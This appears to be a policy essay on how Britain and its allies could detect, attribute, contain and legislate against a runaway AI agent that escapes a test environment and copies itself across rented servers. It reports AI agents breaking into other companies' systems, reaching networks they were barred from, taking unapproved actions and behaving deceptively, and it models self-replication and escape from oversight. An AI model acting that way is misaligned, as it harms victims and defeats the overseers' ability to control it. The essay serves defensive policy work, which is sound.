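Suppose an AI agent escapes a developer's test environment and copies itself to a rented server, that the number of copies then doubles every six hours, and that each copy's server costs £20 an hour to rent. After *t* hours there are 2^(*t*/6) copies, so one copy becomes 256 in 48 hours.

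| Hours since the escape | Copies | Total rent so far |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | £1,800 |
| 48 | 256 | £30,600 |
| 72 | 4,096 | £491,400 |
| 96 | 65,536 | £7.9 million |

Each day of delay multiplies the number of copies by 16. If the authorities act after 72 hours instead of 48, they have 3,840 more copies to find. They also need to remove every copy, because if one survives and keeps replicating at the same rate, there will be 256 again two days later.

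Nobody has shown that a model can copy itself this way. In AISI's 2025 tests, models were weakest at installing a copy and keeping it running. The six-hour doubling time is also invented. If the number of copies doubled only once a day, a day's delay would double it instead of multiplying it by 16.

The growth would also stop well before nine days, the time OpenAI took to connect the Hugging Face break-in with its own models. Doubling every six hours for that long would produce about 69 billion copies, and there aren't enough computers to run them.

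Money is one limit on how long an agent can keep copying itself. An agent with £100,000 of stolen money would run out after about 58 hours, with 512 copies running. Ten times as much money would last only about 20 hours longer, because each doubling of the number of copies costs more than the last. The agent might steal more, but each theft creates another victim who may report it.

The largest AI models also need specialised chips, which are scarce and expensive. If only 1,000 suitable servers were available to rent, the copies would fill them all just before the 60th hour.

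Cloud companies' checks on new customers may matter more than either, because they apply to every new copy. If the checks stopped only half of all attempts to rent a server, the number of copies would grow by half every six hours instead of doubling, and there would be about 26 after 48 hours rather than 256.

### Noticing the escape

The developer has the best chance of noticing an escape first, because it runs the test environment and keeps the logs. According to Somani and colleagues, detection currently relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. If the developer misses the escape, there may be nobody else looking for it. The developer may also see an alert and misjudge it, as OpenAI's staff did on 27 June 2026.

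The hospital would see a break-in, and the cloud company would see a new customer paying for a server. Neither would have much reason to suspect a runaway AI agent until somebody told them that one was missing. RAND's report recommends that governments improve how all these parties share information, including about who is using large amounts of computing power. It also recommends protected channels for whistleblowers, because a developer's employees may know about an escape before their managers are willing to report it.

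Models that anyone can download are harder to deal with. Their developers can't watch how people use or modify them, so the first sign of trouble might come from a victim.

Even a developer that notices an escape promptly can lose time before reporting it. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would require developers to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate emergency containment. If a developer in the scenario discovered the escape after a day and then used the full 24 hours, the number of copies would rise from 16 to 256 before the agency was notified. A short phone call within the first hour, even if the developer was still uncertain, would be more useful, with the written report to follow.

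### Is anybody behind it?

If the hospital reports the break-in and the NCSC's investigators find that an AI agent did it, they still don't know whether a state's hackers sent the agent, a criminal gang did, or nobody did. The traces may look the same in all three cases.

Investigators would probably suspect a state first, with good reason. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), takes its title from a lecture the head of the NCSC gave there in June 2026. By contrast, *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate* (Asokan, 2026) reported on 8 July that the NCSC had not yet detected any attack by a fully autonomous AI system.

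OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face three days later. Four days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. An agency that had to name a culprit during those four days, judging by past cases, could easily and reasonably have blamed human hackers.

Showing that nobody is behind an attack is also harder than showing that somebody is. An intercepted order from a military commander would nearly settle the matter, but an agency that finds no such order may simply have missed it. The best evidence that an agent had no operator would come from its developer, such as a log showing that the agent left its assigned task and attacked the hospital's server. Investigators would still have to ask whether an employee or an intruder had told it to do so. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, there may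 be no log.

An attack could also be both state-launched and outside human control, for example if a state's hackers launch an agent that then ignores their order to stop. The state would still be responsible for the attack. For containment, whether anyone can still stop the agent matters more than who launched it. If a person or government can, pressure on them may end the attack. Otherwise, the defenders have only technical measures.

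Blaming the wrong party could do more harm than the original incident. Suppose ministers publicly blame a rival state for an AI agent that has no operator, and order a cyberattack in response. The rival knows it did nothing, so it may see the accusation as a pretext and retaliate. Meanwhile, copies of the agent keep spreading, perhaps on servers in that country, whose government is now unwilling to help.

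Ministers could also make the opposite mistake and treat a state's attack as an accident. If they then share their evidence with that state, they show the attackers what the defenders can see. If they wrongly blame a criminal gang for what an AI system is doing, the police may make arrests and everyone may relax while copies of the system keep running.

*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that when a foreign connection seems plausible, officials exchange limited evidence with the other country and clarify intentions before accusing anyone in public. They would do this through a technical channel, and the difficult part is setting it up before an incident happens.

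Containment shouldn't wait until investigators know who, if anyone, is directing the system. Suspending a server that is attacking a hospital makes sense in any case, and in the scenario a day's delay multiplies the copies by 16. Arrests, sanctions and retaliation do depend on who is directing the system, but waiting a day to accuse a foreign government does very little harm.

### Who takes charge?

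Governments have rehearsed this kind of decision, and the results weren't very encouraging. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises that RAND Europe developed with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model from a government-backed developer, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks.

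The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They had no trustworthy way to judge the model's risks independently, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. They also hesitated to act against a company that their government had promoted and funded. In the second half of the exercise, an equally capable rival model appeared with few safeguards and was free to download, and the government lost most of its influence over the problem.

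The exercises concerned misuse, so they don't show how ministers would handle an agent with no operator. The delays would probably be longer, because officials would also have to argue about whether anyone was directing it.

Choosing a threshold is difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 2 includes isolated, sporadic incidents, Level 3 requires a consistent pattern across different uses, and Level 5 means that control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work and the harm is large. The scale seems well suited to a problem that builds over months. But in the spread scenario, the first copy would look like an isolated incident, and officials who waited for a pattern might be dealing with hundreds of copies before they recognized it.

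A post on the forum LessWrong, *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggests a better rule for fast incidents. A few events, including the theft or escape of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over its system, would trigger escalation immediately, before anyone had confirmed harm. This rule would cause false alarms, but a few officials losing a night's sleep several times a year is a small harm compared with another four doublings.

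Somebody then has to lead the response, and Britain has several candidates. The NCSC already helps victims of cyberattacks, AISI understands the models best, MI5's new assessment centre judges the threat, and the police investigate crimes. The NCSC seems the natural choice for the first hours, with AISI advising it, because most of the urgent work would be ordinary cyber defence done unusually fast. Ministers would have to take over for anything involving another state.

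*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, a group of the president's most senior security officials. Such a committee is the right body to decide on retaliation, but it is too slow to direct the rest of the response. In the scenario, the number of copies of the AI could double while members were travelling to the meeting, so technical staff would need permission in advance to take limited steps on their own.

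China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). The United States has no federal plan for what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold of capability, according to *AI security policy*, a summary of the work of The Future Society, a non-profit organisation. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, describes how AI companies are preparing for the worst case, though handling a public revolt is a different problem from finding escaped copies of an AI system.

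A plan can list a danger that no one is ready for. The Future Society (2026) concluded from the 2025 Athens Roundtable, a meeting on AI policy, that the capacity to respond to AI incidents "exists on paper only". RAND's report recommends that developers write down how they will escalate an incident and practise it regularly, which would test whether they are ready.

### Cutting off servers, money and access

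A developer's options at this stage depend on where the model is running. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked other companies' computers, but the model was still running on computers that OpenAI controlled, so staff could stop the agents by ending the test. OpenAI's later 35-second halt also relies on that control, so it would not stop a copy whose weights are on a server elsewhere. For this reason, RAND's report recommends that governments help protect model weights from theft.

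The cloud companies that own the servers are then the ones who can stop it. They know which accounts are renting machines and how each customer pays. The developer can help them recognise its model, banks can freeze the payments, and victims can cancel stolen passwords. A government could put these groups in touch and might need to order some of them to act, which raises separate questions about its legal powers.

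The action has to be nearly simultaneous. Suppose the 256 copies are spread evenly over four cloud companies, and three immediately suspend the 64 copies each hosts. If the fourth waits a day for legal advice, its 64 copies become 1,024, four times the original total.

Governments trying to contain an escaped AI system might not know which companies to contact. No American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them, according to The Future Society. The House of Lords Library notes that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, wants cloud companies to be legally liable for escaped AI systems on their hardware. Liability would give these companies a reason to look for such systems.

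Acting too broadly is also dangerous. A cloud company that suspends every account that resembles the agent's will cut off some innocent customers, and one of them may be a hospital that keeps its patient records there. The person making that decision would need to know what else runs on those servers, but the cloud company often knows who a customer is without knowing what would happen if the service stopped.

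### Restoring systems and learning from the incident

The hospital has most of the information needed for recovery. Only its staff know what its systems should look like, which ones doctors need first and how long the wards can manage on paper. But they need the developer's help to learn what the agent did while it was inside the systems. If the developer's log is incomplete, the hospital might restore a backup that includes a program the agent left behind, or reconnect a server before anyone has cancelled the stolen passwords.

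The hospital also has to decide whether to switch off its own AI tools, some of which may use the same model as the runaway agent. Switching them off would slow the recovery, but leaving them on means trusting a model that has just behaved badly somewhere else. The answer probably depends on what each tool can reach, since a program that summarises letters is much less worrying than one that manages passwords.

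In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent part of life and argues that countries should make resilience central to their AI strategy. If he is right, enabling a hospital to work for three days without its network is worth more than any single improvement in detection, and would also better prepare it for a flood or an attack by a criminal gang.

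Learning from an incident is the step that organisations most easily neglect, because the emergency is over by the time they reach it. The developer holds most of the evidence and has commercial and legal reasons to keep it private. The Future Society lists, among the main unsolved problems, the difficulty of encouraging companies to disclose incidents and the poor documentation of systems already in use.

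Under the 2025 proposal for an incident regime, a developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model, a set of claims about why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident that the company should report, even if it harmed nobody.

The September 2026 escape at OpenAI shows how this could work, although it happened in training and the proposal covers models that a developer is about to release. OpenAI's argument that the training was safe depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet, but the model reached it. Under a similar rule for training, OpenAI would have had to report this immediately, without first deciding whether a visit to a public chatbot was serious. The proposal's weakness is that the developer writes the claims. Vague claims are hard to contradict, so an agency would have to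 insist on specific ones.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* describes interim advice that Britain's cyber agency published on 20 August in response to unsanctioned actions by several AI models that summer, with formal guidance to follow. Publishing imperfect advice within weeks was better than waiting for a finished version, because the models were changing so fast.

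### GCHQ's plan for defensive agents

If attacks move faster than people can respond, one answer is to let software respond. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced plans for a national cyber shield in April 2026. Keast-Butler took up the idea in her GCHQ lecture a month later. She said that GCHQ had a blueprint to "hardwire cutting-edge agentic AI into machine speed cyber defence", but gave few details. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up ‘hybrid activity’ against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) reproduces the text of the lecture.

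In July, the NCSC said Cyber Shield would use pairs of AI agents. A "red" agent would look for weaknesses, as an attacker would, and a "blue" agent would defend the system in real time. According to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, the agents would work across critical national infrastructure, under the control of the organisations that own the systems.

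In the hospital example, a red agent might find the unpatched server before the runaway agent did. A blue agent could then repair the server, or disconnect it until someone else could. The NCSC also wants agents to share what they learn across organisations and to block malicious websites across the country within moments. None of this requires knowing who is behind an attack, so it is useful against an agent with no operator. But Cyber Shield would protect only the systems it covers, and would do little about copies of the agent running on rented servers abroad.

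Much of the UK's planned national cyber shield doesn't exist yet. Automated scanning of British networks already happens in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, and the NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research progress. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* reported in May that GCHQ planned to have the system running within five years, but the NCSC's July plan gave no date. If runaway AI agents become a serious threat in the next year or two, most of the shield will not be ready in time to deal with the first of them.

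Two government pilot projects using frontier AI had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems by October 2026, according to the Cabinet Office.

Security specialists liked the plan's ambition but doubted that it could be carried out. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Jepson of the security company CybaVerse pointed out that many organisations suffer break-ins because of weak passwords and badly configured systems, which are failures of management as much as technology. Kevin Marriott of Immersive, another security company, asked what would happen to the weaknesses the agents find. A hospital with three technicians and 400 known flaws would not obviously benefit from learning about 4,000 more unless the agents could also fix them.

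GCHQ also can't easily avoid depending on frontier AI companies. A commentary published by RUSI predicts that many organisations will have to use these companies' defensive tools, because people can't simply do the same work by hand. The services would then rely on the companies whose models they may one day have to contain.

### Who would oversee the defenders?

Cyber Shield would place autonomous AI systems inside energy, water and healthcare networks and allow them to make changes there. According to the House of Lords Library, the Center for AI Safety thinks nobody should use autonomous AI in settings such as critical infrastructure. Britain's guidance is less strict but still hard to reconcile with the plan. As co-author of the Five Eyes guidance, the NCSC told organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks. It also told them to "never grant an agent unrestricted access to sensitive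 data or critical systems", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. The NCSC says an agent that an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain is "not ready for deployment".

About four weeks after publishing the plan for Cyber Shield, the NCSC warned that recent incidents had involved unauthorised actions and what it called human-like deceptive behaviour by frontier models. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that it called for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight. GCHQ can reasonably use AI in defence while warning about its risks, because refusing to use it would leave the advantage with attackers. But the defensive agents should have to meet the same standard the NCSC sets for other organisations' agents.

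The hardest part is speed. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the NCSC's August advice distinguishes between systems in which people approve each action, systems that people watch and can intervene in, and systems that run without human review. It recommends human oversight for higher-risk uses. Cyber Shield would lose the machine speed that justifies it if a person had to approve every action, but without human approval an error could spread before anyone saw it.

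Suppose the agents make 10,000 changes a day across the country and 99.9% are correct. They would still make ten mistakes a day, and one of those might disconnect a hospital from its laboratory. So it makes sense to sort actions by how easily they can be undone. An agent could block a suspicious website for an hour without approval, because a mistake would be temporary and do little harm. It should need a person's approval to shut down a pumping station or delete an account. Engineers at each organisation would have to list which actions need approval, since GCHQ doesn't know which of a water company's machines can safely stop.

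Dave Chismon makes a similar point in the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, quoting a maxim that an attacker's problems are technical and a defender's are political. A defender who crashes a hospital server closes a ward and has to explain why, while an attacker who crashes it loses a target.

The agents could also all make the same mistake at once. If they all use the same model, they may have the same weaknesses, and if they share what they learn, one agent's false alarm could spread to the rest. Using different models for the red and blue agents would help, as would a short delay before an agent acts on another organisation's warning, except in an emergency.

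The red agents need care because they are good at hacking and have a list of the country's weak points. In July 2026 AISI gave test agents an incomplete account of what they could do on the internet, and some of them took actions it hadn't approved. A red agent testing a power company would need limits enforced by the network as well as written instructions. Its actions would also have to be easy to identify. Otherwise investigators might mistake it for an intruder or, worse, assume that a real intruder was the red agent.

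Each agent needs an owner who can stop it. The NCSC advises organisations to name the people responsible for an agent and to keep an emergency shutdown that can "pull the plug", CIR Magazine reports. The Cyber Shield plan gives control to the organisations that own the systems but also envisages operations at national level. It would need a clear rule for when the NCSC wants the agents to continue and a hospital wants them to stop. The hospital should probably decide what happens on its own network, because it will notice first if patients are in danger.

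GCHQ also shouldn't be the only judge of whether its agents are ready, since the NCSC is both designing the system and writing the guidance on using such systems safely. AISI could test the agents for the same behaviour it looks for in commercial models, and it knows from experience how such tests go wrong.

Finally, people must still be able to defend these networks without the agents. Technicians who have watched software do their work for five years may forget how to do it, much as the doctors in the clinical study became worse at finding tumours unaided. If a hospital is defenceless without its agents, its staff will be very reluctant to switch them off when they suspect something is wrong. Regular practice with the agents off would show whether staff could manage.

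## What legal powers and international agreements would defence need?

The British state could probably stop a runaway AI agent on a server in Britain today, using laws that Parliament wrote to deal with floods and spying. It has much less power over a server abroad, and it can't make an AI company hand over a model for testing before anything goes wrong. California and New York have gone further than Britain by passing laws that make large developers report serious incidents. The head of MI6 has called for crisis hotlines with China, but nobody has announced one.

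### Britain's missing AI law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise. The House of Lords Library traces what happened next. In March 2025 a minister said the government was still refining its proposals. In June *The Guardian* reported that ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one, planned for the next parliamentary session. By December Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, was considering "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one large bill.

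A year later, the government had still not passed the law. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on 30 November, names only one bill that the government intends to pass, and it is about cyber security. The government has also not carried out its January 2025 plan to put the AI Security Institute (AISI) on a statutory footing, so AISI's access to models is still voluntary. Burnham "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they can decline.

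The voluntary system has achieved a fair amount. AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by January 2026. Companies may well show more to a laboratory that helps them than to a regulator that can fine them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

Voluntary cooperation from AI companies is least dependable after an incident, when a company's logs may embarrass it. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) is a transcript of the prime minister's session with senior MPs. In it, Liam Byrne complains that Anthropic redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but outsiders can't judge them without seeing what it removed.

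A legal right to inspect companies would also need inspectors. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, made this point in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, using the example of the industrial revolution (Narayan, 2026). Parliament's early laws on child labour achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, and the factory inspectorate of 1833 began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI has a better start, with over a hundred technical experts, but the industry they study changes much faster than cotton spinning did.

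The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent AI research organisation, has proposed a law similar to the one the government keeps postponing. It wants Parliament to give government and regulators the power to define what "safe" means, to require tests of general-purpose models before release, and to let regulators intervene when a model poses serious risks. Developers would have to report to the authorities, and the law would hold both them and the platforms that offer their models accountable.

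The main objection is that companies would move their laboratories, and the growth that comes with them, to other countries. This is a serious concern for a country that wants AI investment, but it applies less to companies that only sell their models in Britain, because they would have to give up their British customers to escape the rules. I think it would be a bigger weakness if the law covered only models being prepared for release. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, so a test before release would have come too late or not at all.

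### The debate on MI5's warning

On 8 January 2026, the House of Lords took up Lord Fairfax's question about McCallum's speech. The Home Office had already acknowledged, in a written answer three weeks after the speech, that the misuse of AI or loss of control over it "poses serious risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025), and peers wanted to know what the government would do about those risks.

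Fairfax, whose speech the campaign group ControlAI helped prepare, asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. This went far beyond McCallum's remarks on autonomous AI, which mentioned neither superintelligence nor extinction. The debate transcript (Parallel Parliament, 2026) also includes more modest ideas. Baroness Kidron wanted AISI to have more autonomy and power, and Lord Goldsmith asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. Baroness Bennett was sceptical about human-level AI and worried more about power cuts, having just read about one that affected 45,000 households in Berlin.

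Lord Leong replied for the government that "most AI should be regulated at the point of use". Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this would let developers of general AI escape regulation. Leong said the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally thought one bill covering everything would be very difficult. He didn't answer Fairfax's three requests or Goldsmith's question about shutdowns, though he promised to write to peers about anything he had missed.

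Regulating AI at the point of use makes little sense for a runaway agent, because the agent has no user. A hospital whose server the agent hijacks isn't using it, and the developer, whom the law most needs to reach, is far from the point of use. The approach works better for a bank that uses AI to decide who gets a loan, because the bank already has a regulator and its customers can complain.

The government kept to this position for months. Leong told peers on 22 January that it was taking a "proportionate, context-based approach" (Parallel Parliament, 2026), and in June a minister was still defending sector-based regulators. The summer's incidents seem to have changed its tone. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament on 7 September, the AI minister described agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI that had gone beyond what their operators intended. Five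 weeks later he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

### What the cyber security bill could do

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to that legislation. It toughens the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and gives organisations 24 hours to report a serious attack. The bill was in its remaining Commons stages on 16 June, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Peers were debating it by September, and on 30 November the government was still promising to pass it.

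In October the Cabinet Office said it would explore strengthening the bill against loss of control. Accounts of what followed differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes an amendment of 19 October that would help the government learn how AI security incidents happen but leave the details to later regulations and consultation. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a clause from about the same time that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

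These may well describe the same clause, since a power to learn from incidents could require a power to inspect the company involved. If Smith's reading is right, AISI's access, which is now voluntary, could become compulsory without an AI bill. Much would depend on the later regulations and on whether a company in San Francisco would obey them.

Peers also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. According to the headline of a Russian news report, Antipov's *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* (2026), this could in an extreme case mean shutting down a whole data centre. Critics replied that Britain also has to rely less on foreign technology. A minister will hesitate to shut down a service that hospitals and councils depend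 on. The government's November summary of the bill doesn't mention a kill switch.

### Stopping one server in Britain

Suppose a copy of the runaway agent from the hospital example is running on a rented server in a data centre in Slough. The cloud company can suspend the account under its own contract, and a phone call from the National Cyber Security Centre would usually persuade it to do so. Legal powers matter if the company refuses, wants an order to protect it from customers' claims, or can't isolate the agent without cutting off other people.

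The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the most powerful law available. It lets the government make emergency regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament, including regulations to seize or destroy property. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them. The government can make them only if there is an emergency, the need is urgent, and existing law is too slow or too weak. The Act counts a threat to national security as an emergency only if it comes from war or terrorism, so a runaway agent would not qualify on that ground.

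The agent could still qualify by threatening serious damage to human welfare, which the Act defines to include disruption to health services, energy, money and communications. An agent running on one rented server would almost certainly fail that test. It might pass if it took ten hospitals offline on the same night, but by then there could be thousands of copies. The government didn't use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so officials would be using them for the first time in an unfamiliar crisis.

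The cyber security bill would suit the Slough server better. When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, it said that ministers would be able to order regulated organisations to take specific steps against a threat to national security, such as isolating a high-risk system. A data centre covered by the bill could receive such an order within hours. But this power won't exist until the bill becomes law, and lawyers might argue about whether an agent that nobody sent is the kind of threat Parliament meant.

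The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the intelligence services hack into equipment under a warrant. A minister issues the warrant and a senior judge approves it, although in urgent cases the judge can decide up to three working days later. A warrant can cover equipment in a particular place, or equipment that may be in use for a particular activity, and the Act doesn't require a human suspect, so a warrant could probably cover the Slough server.

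However, these warrants are for obtaining information. GCHQ could use one to read the agent's files and find the other copies, which might be the most valuable step in that night's response. GCHQ would need a different authorisation to disable the agent, probably under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, which allows a minister to authorise interference with property. Officials would do well to prepare both applications in advance, because an agent that copies itself every six hours would keep spreading while they prepared the second.

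### The same server abroad

If the server were in another country, emergency regulations could make British internet companies block connections to it. That would protect the hospital for a while, but the regulations couldn't make anybody abroad switch the server off. The cyber security bill would have little effect on a foreign data centre, unless the October clause applies to the company that runs it.

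| Legal route | Server in Britain | Same server abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the cloud company | Usually enough | Often enough if the company also does business in Britain |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Could force a shutdown in a serious emergency | Could block British connections to it |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Could order the data centre to isolate it, once the bill is law | Little effect, unless the October clause applies |
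| Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Could search it for information | Could search it, but the host country may object |
| Intelligence Services Act 1994 | Could authorise disabling it | Could authorise disabling it, probably in breach of the host country's law |

The 1994 Act lets a minister authorise MI6 or GCHQ to do things abroad that would otherwise break British law, but the authorisation protects officers from prosecution only in Britain. If the server is in a friendly country, it would be quicker and safer to ask that country's authorities to act. Each member of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, already has a 24-hour contact point for urgent requests, although these contacts mainly preserve and collect evidence.

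If the server is in China, which isn't a member, GCHQ could try to disable it secretly. Chinese defenders might then discover the British intrusion before they discovered the runaway agent, and conclude that Britain was attacking them. This risk is the best argument for a hotline, because Britain's legal powers are least useful where a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

### Voluntary promises in Washington

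The United States matters more than Britain to most of these questions, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are American companies. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not only for machines far beyond human ability. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) explains that an executive order issued the same day as the accord told federal agencies to adopt the term and left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

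According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. These commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before anyone has to settle the standards. An auditor can still start by checking whether a company follows its own safety rules. But each company is hiring the people who will judge it, and missing the deadline would break a promise, not a law. An outside auditor at OpenAI might have asked in June why staff had let the test continue after an alert, but OpenAI might not have had to act on the answer.

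### How quickly must a company report?

Some American states require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. The New York law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

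The July incident shows what difference the deadlines could make. OpenAI's staff saw an alert on 27 June, the agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its models were responsible.

| Time allowed | Report due if the clock started on 27 June | Report due if it started on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (British cyber security bill) | 28 June | 21 July |
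| 72 hours (New York) | 30 June | 23 July |
| 15 days (California) | 12 July | 4 August |

This only compares deadlines, since New York's law wasn't yet in force and the British bill is not aimed at AI developers. If the reporting period had started on 27 June, officials would have received a report under a 72-hour rule 11 days before the break-in, while California's deadline would have fallen in the middle of it. If the period had started on 20 July, every report would have come after the damage.

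When a reporting deadline starts matters more than how many hours it allows. No deadline would have started on 27 June, because staff judged that the run could continue. Even the break-in might not have counted as a reportable incident under California's SB 53. The law's definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, but nobody was hurt. It also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers could still have been disputing whether the break-in qualified when the 15-day reporting deadline passed.

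A duty to report near misses would deal with this better than a shorter deadline. It could require a report whenever a model reaches a network that the developer had said it couldn't reach, even if no one is harmed. The British government is considering near-miss reporting, so its unfinished plans could be more useful here than either American law.

An Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors under the White House accord have no such statutory backing.

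### What Congress might add

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The proposals differ in how early the government could step in. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but this would do little about research models the company never plans to release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and could let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also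 make developers liable for harm their models' unintended actions cause to others, so a company in Hugging Face's position could claim compensation.

The SAFE AI Act is the closest fit to what went wrong in July, because evaluators inside OpenAI would have had at least a chance of seeing the June alert. Burnham suggested a similar arrangement on 30 November, when he told MPs that independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs". Most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it.

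### A hotline to Beijing

In her Doha speech, Metreweli proposed working with China on AI, while calling the country a continuing security challenge. In her view, the two countries could "agree on crisis hotlines and incident reporting" even if they disagreed about other things, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). She announced no agreement or timetable. China backed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but that declaration didn't set up a hotline either.

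*MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she also asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent testers examine their models before release, because "Released models cannot be recalled". Testing might prevent an incident, while a hotline is for use in the hours after one has started.

Washington and Moscow set up the best-known hotline in 1963, after messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. An AI hotline could save a similar amount of time. If an attack on the hospital came from a Chinese server, British officials could send the server's address, say they suspected a runaway agent and ask Chinese officials to suspend it. They could also warn Beijing if an agent escaped from a British test, before anyone in China mistook it for an attack.

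A hotline should probably be used to request actions that the other side can be seen to take, because either side could lie over it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose British investigators see a 50% chance that China launched the agent. An innocent government would deny it, and a guilty one would probably deny it nine times out of ten, so a denial would raise the chance of innocence only to about 53%. If an innocent government would suspend the server within an hour 80% of the time and a guilty one only 20%, a prompt suspension would raise the chance of innocence from 50% to 80%.

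A hotline also can't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart. A line between technical staff, with regular test calls, might work more reliably during a political dispute than one between ministers.

Rivalry over AI creates a problem that nuclear hotlines mostly avoided. To explain an escape, a government may have to reveal what its best model can do, which is a commercial and military secret. Each side could use a warning to learn about the other's research, or send a false one to make the other stop work. Telecompaper reports that the changes to Britain's cyber security bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes. Britain might therefore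 also be legally unable to give Beijing a report that a company files under the new law, however urgent it was.

A hotline is still a reasonable idea, because it is cheap and requires much less trust than a treaty. But officials could use it only after somebody had noticed that an AI had escaped.

### Britain's plan for the G20

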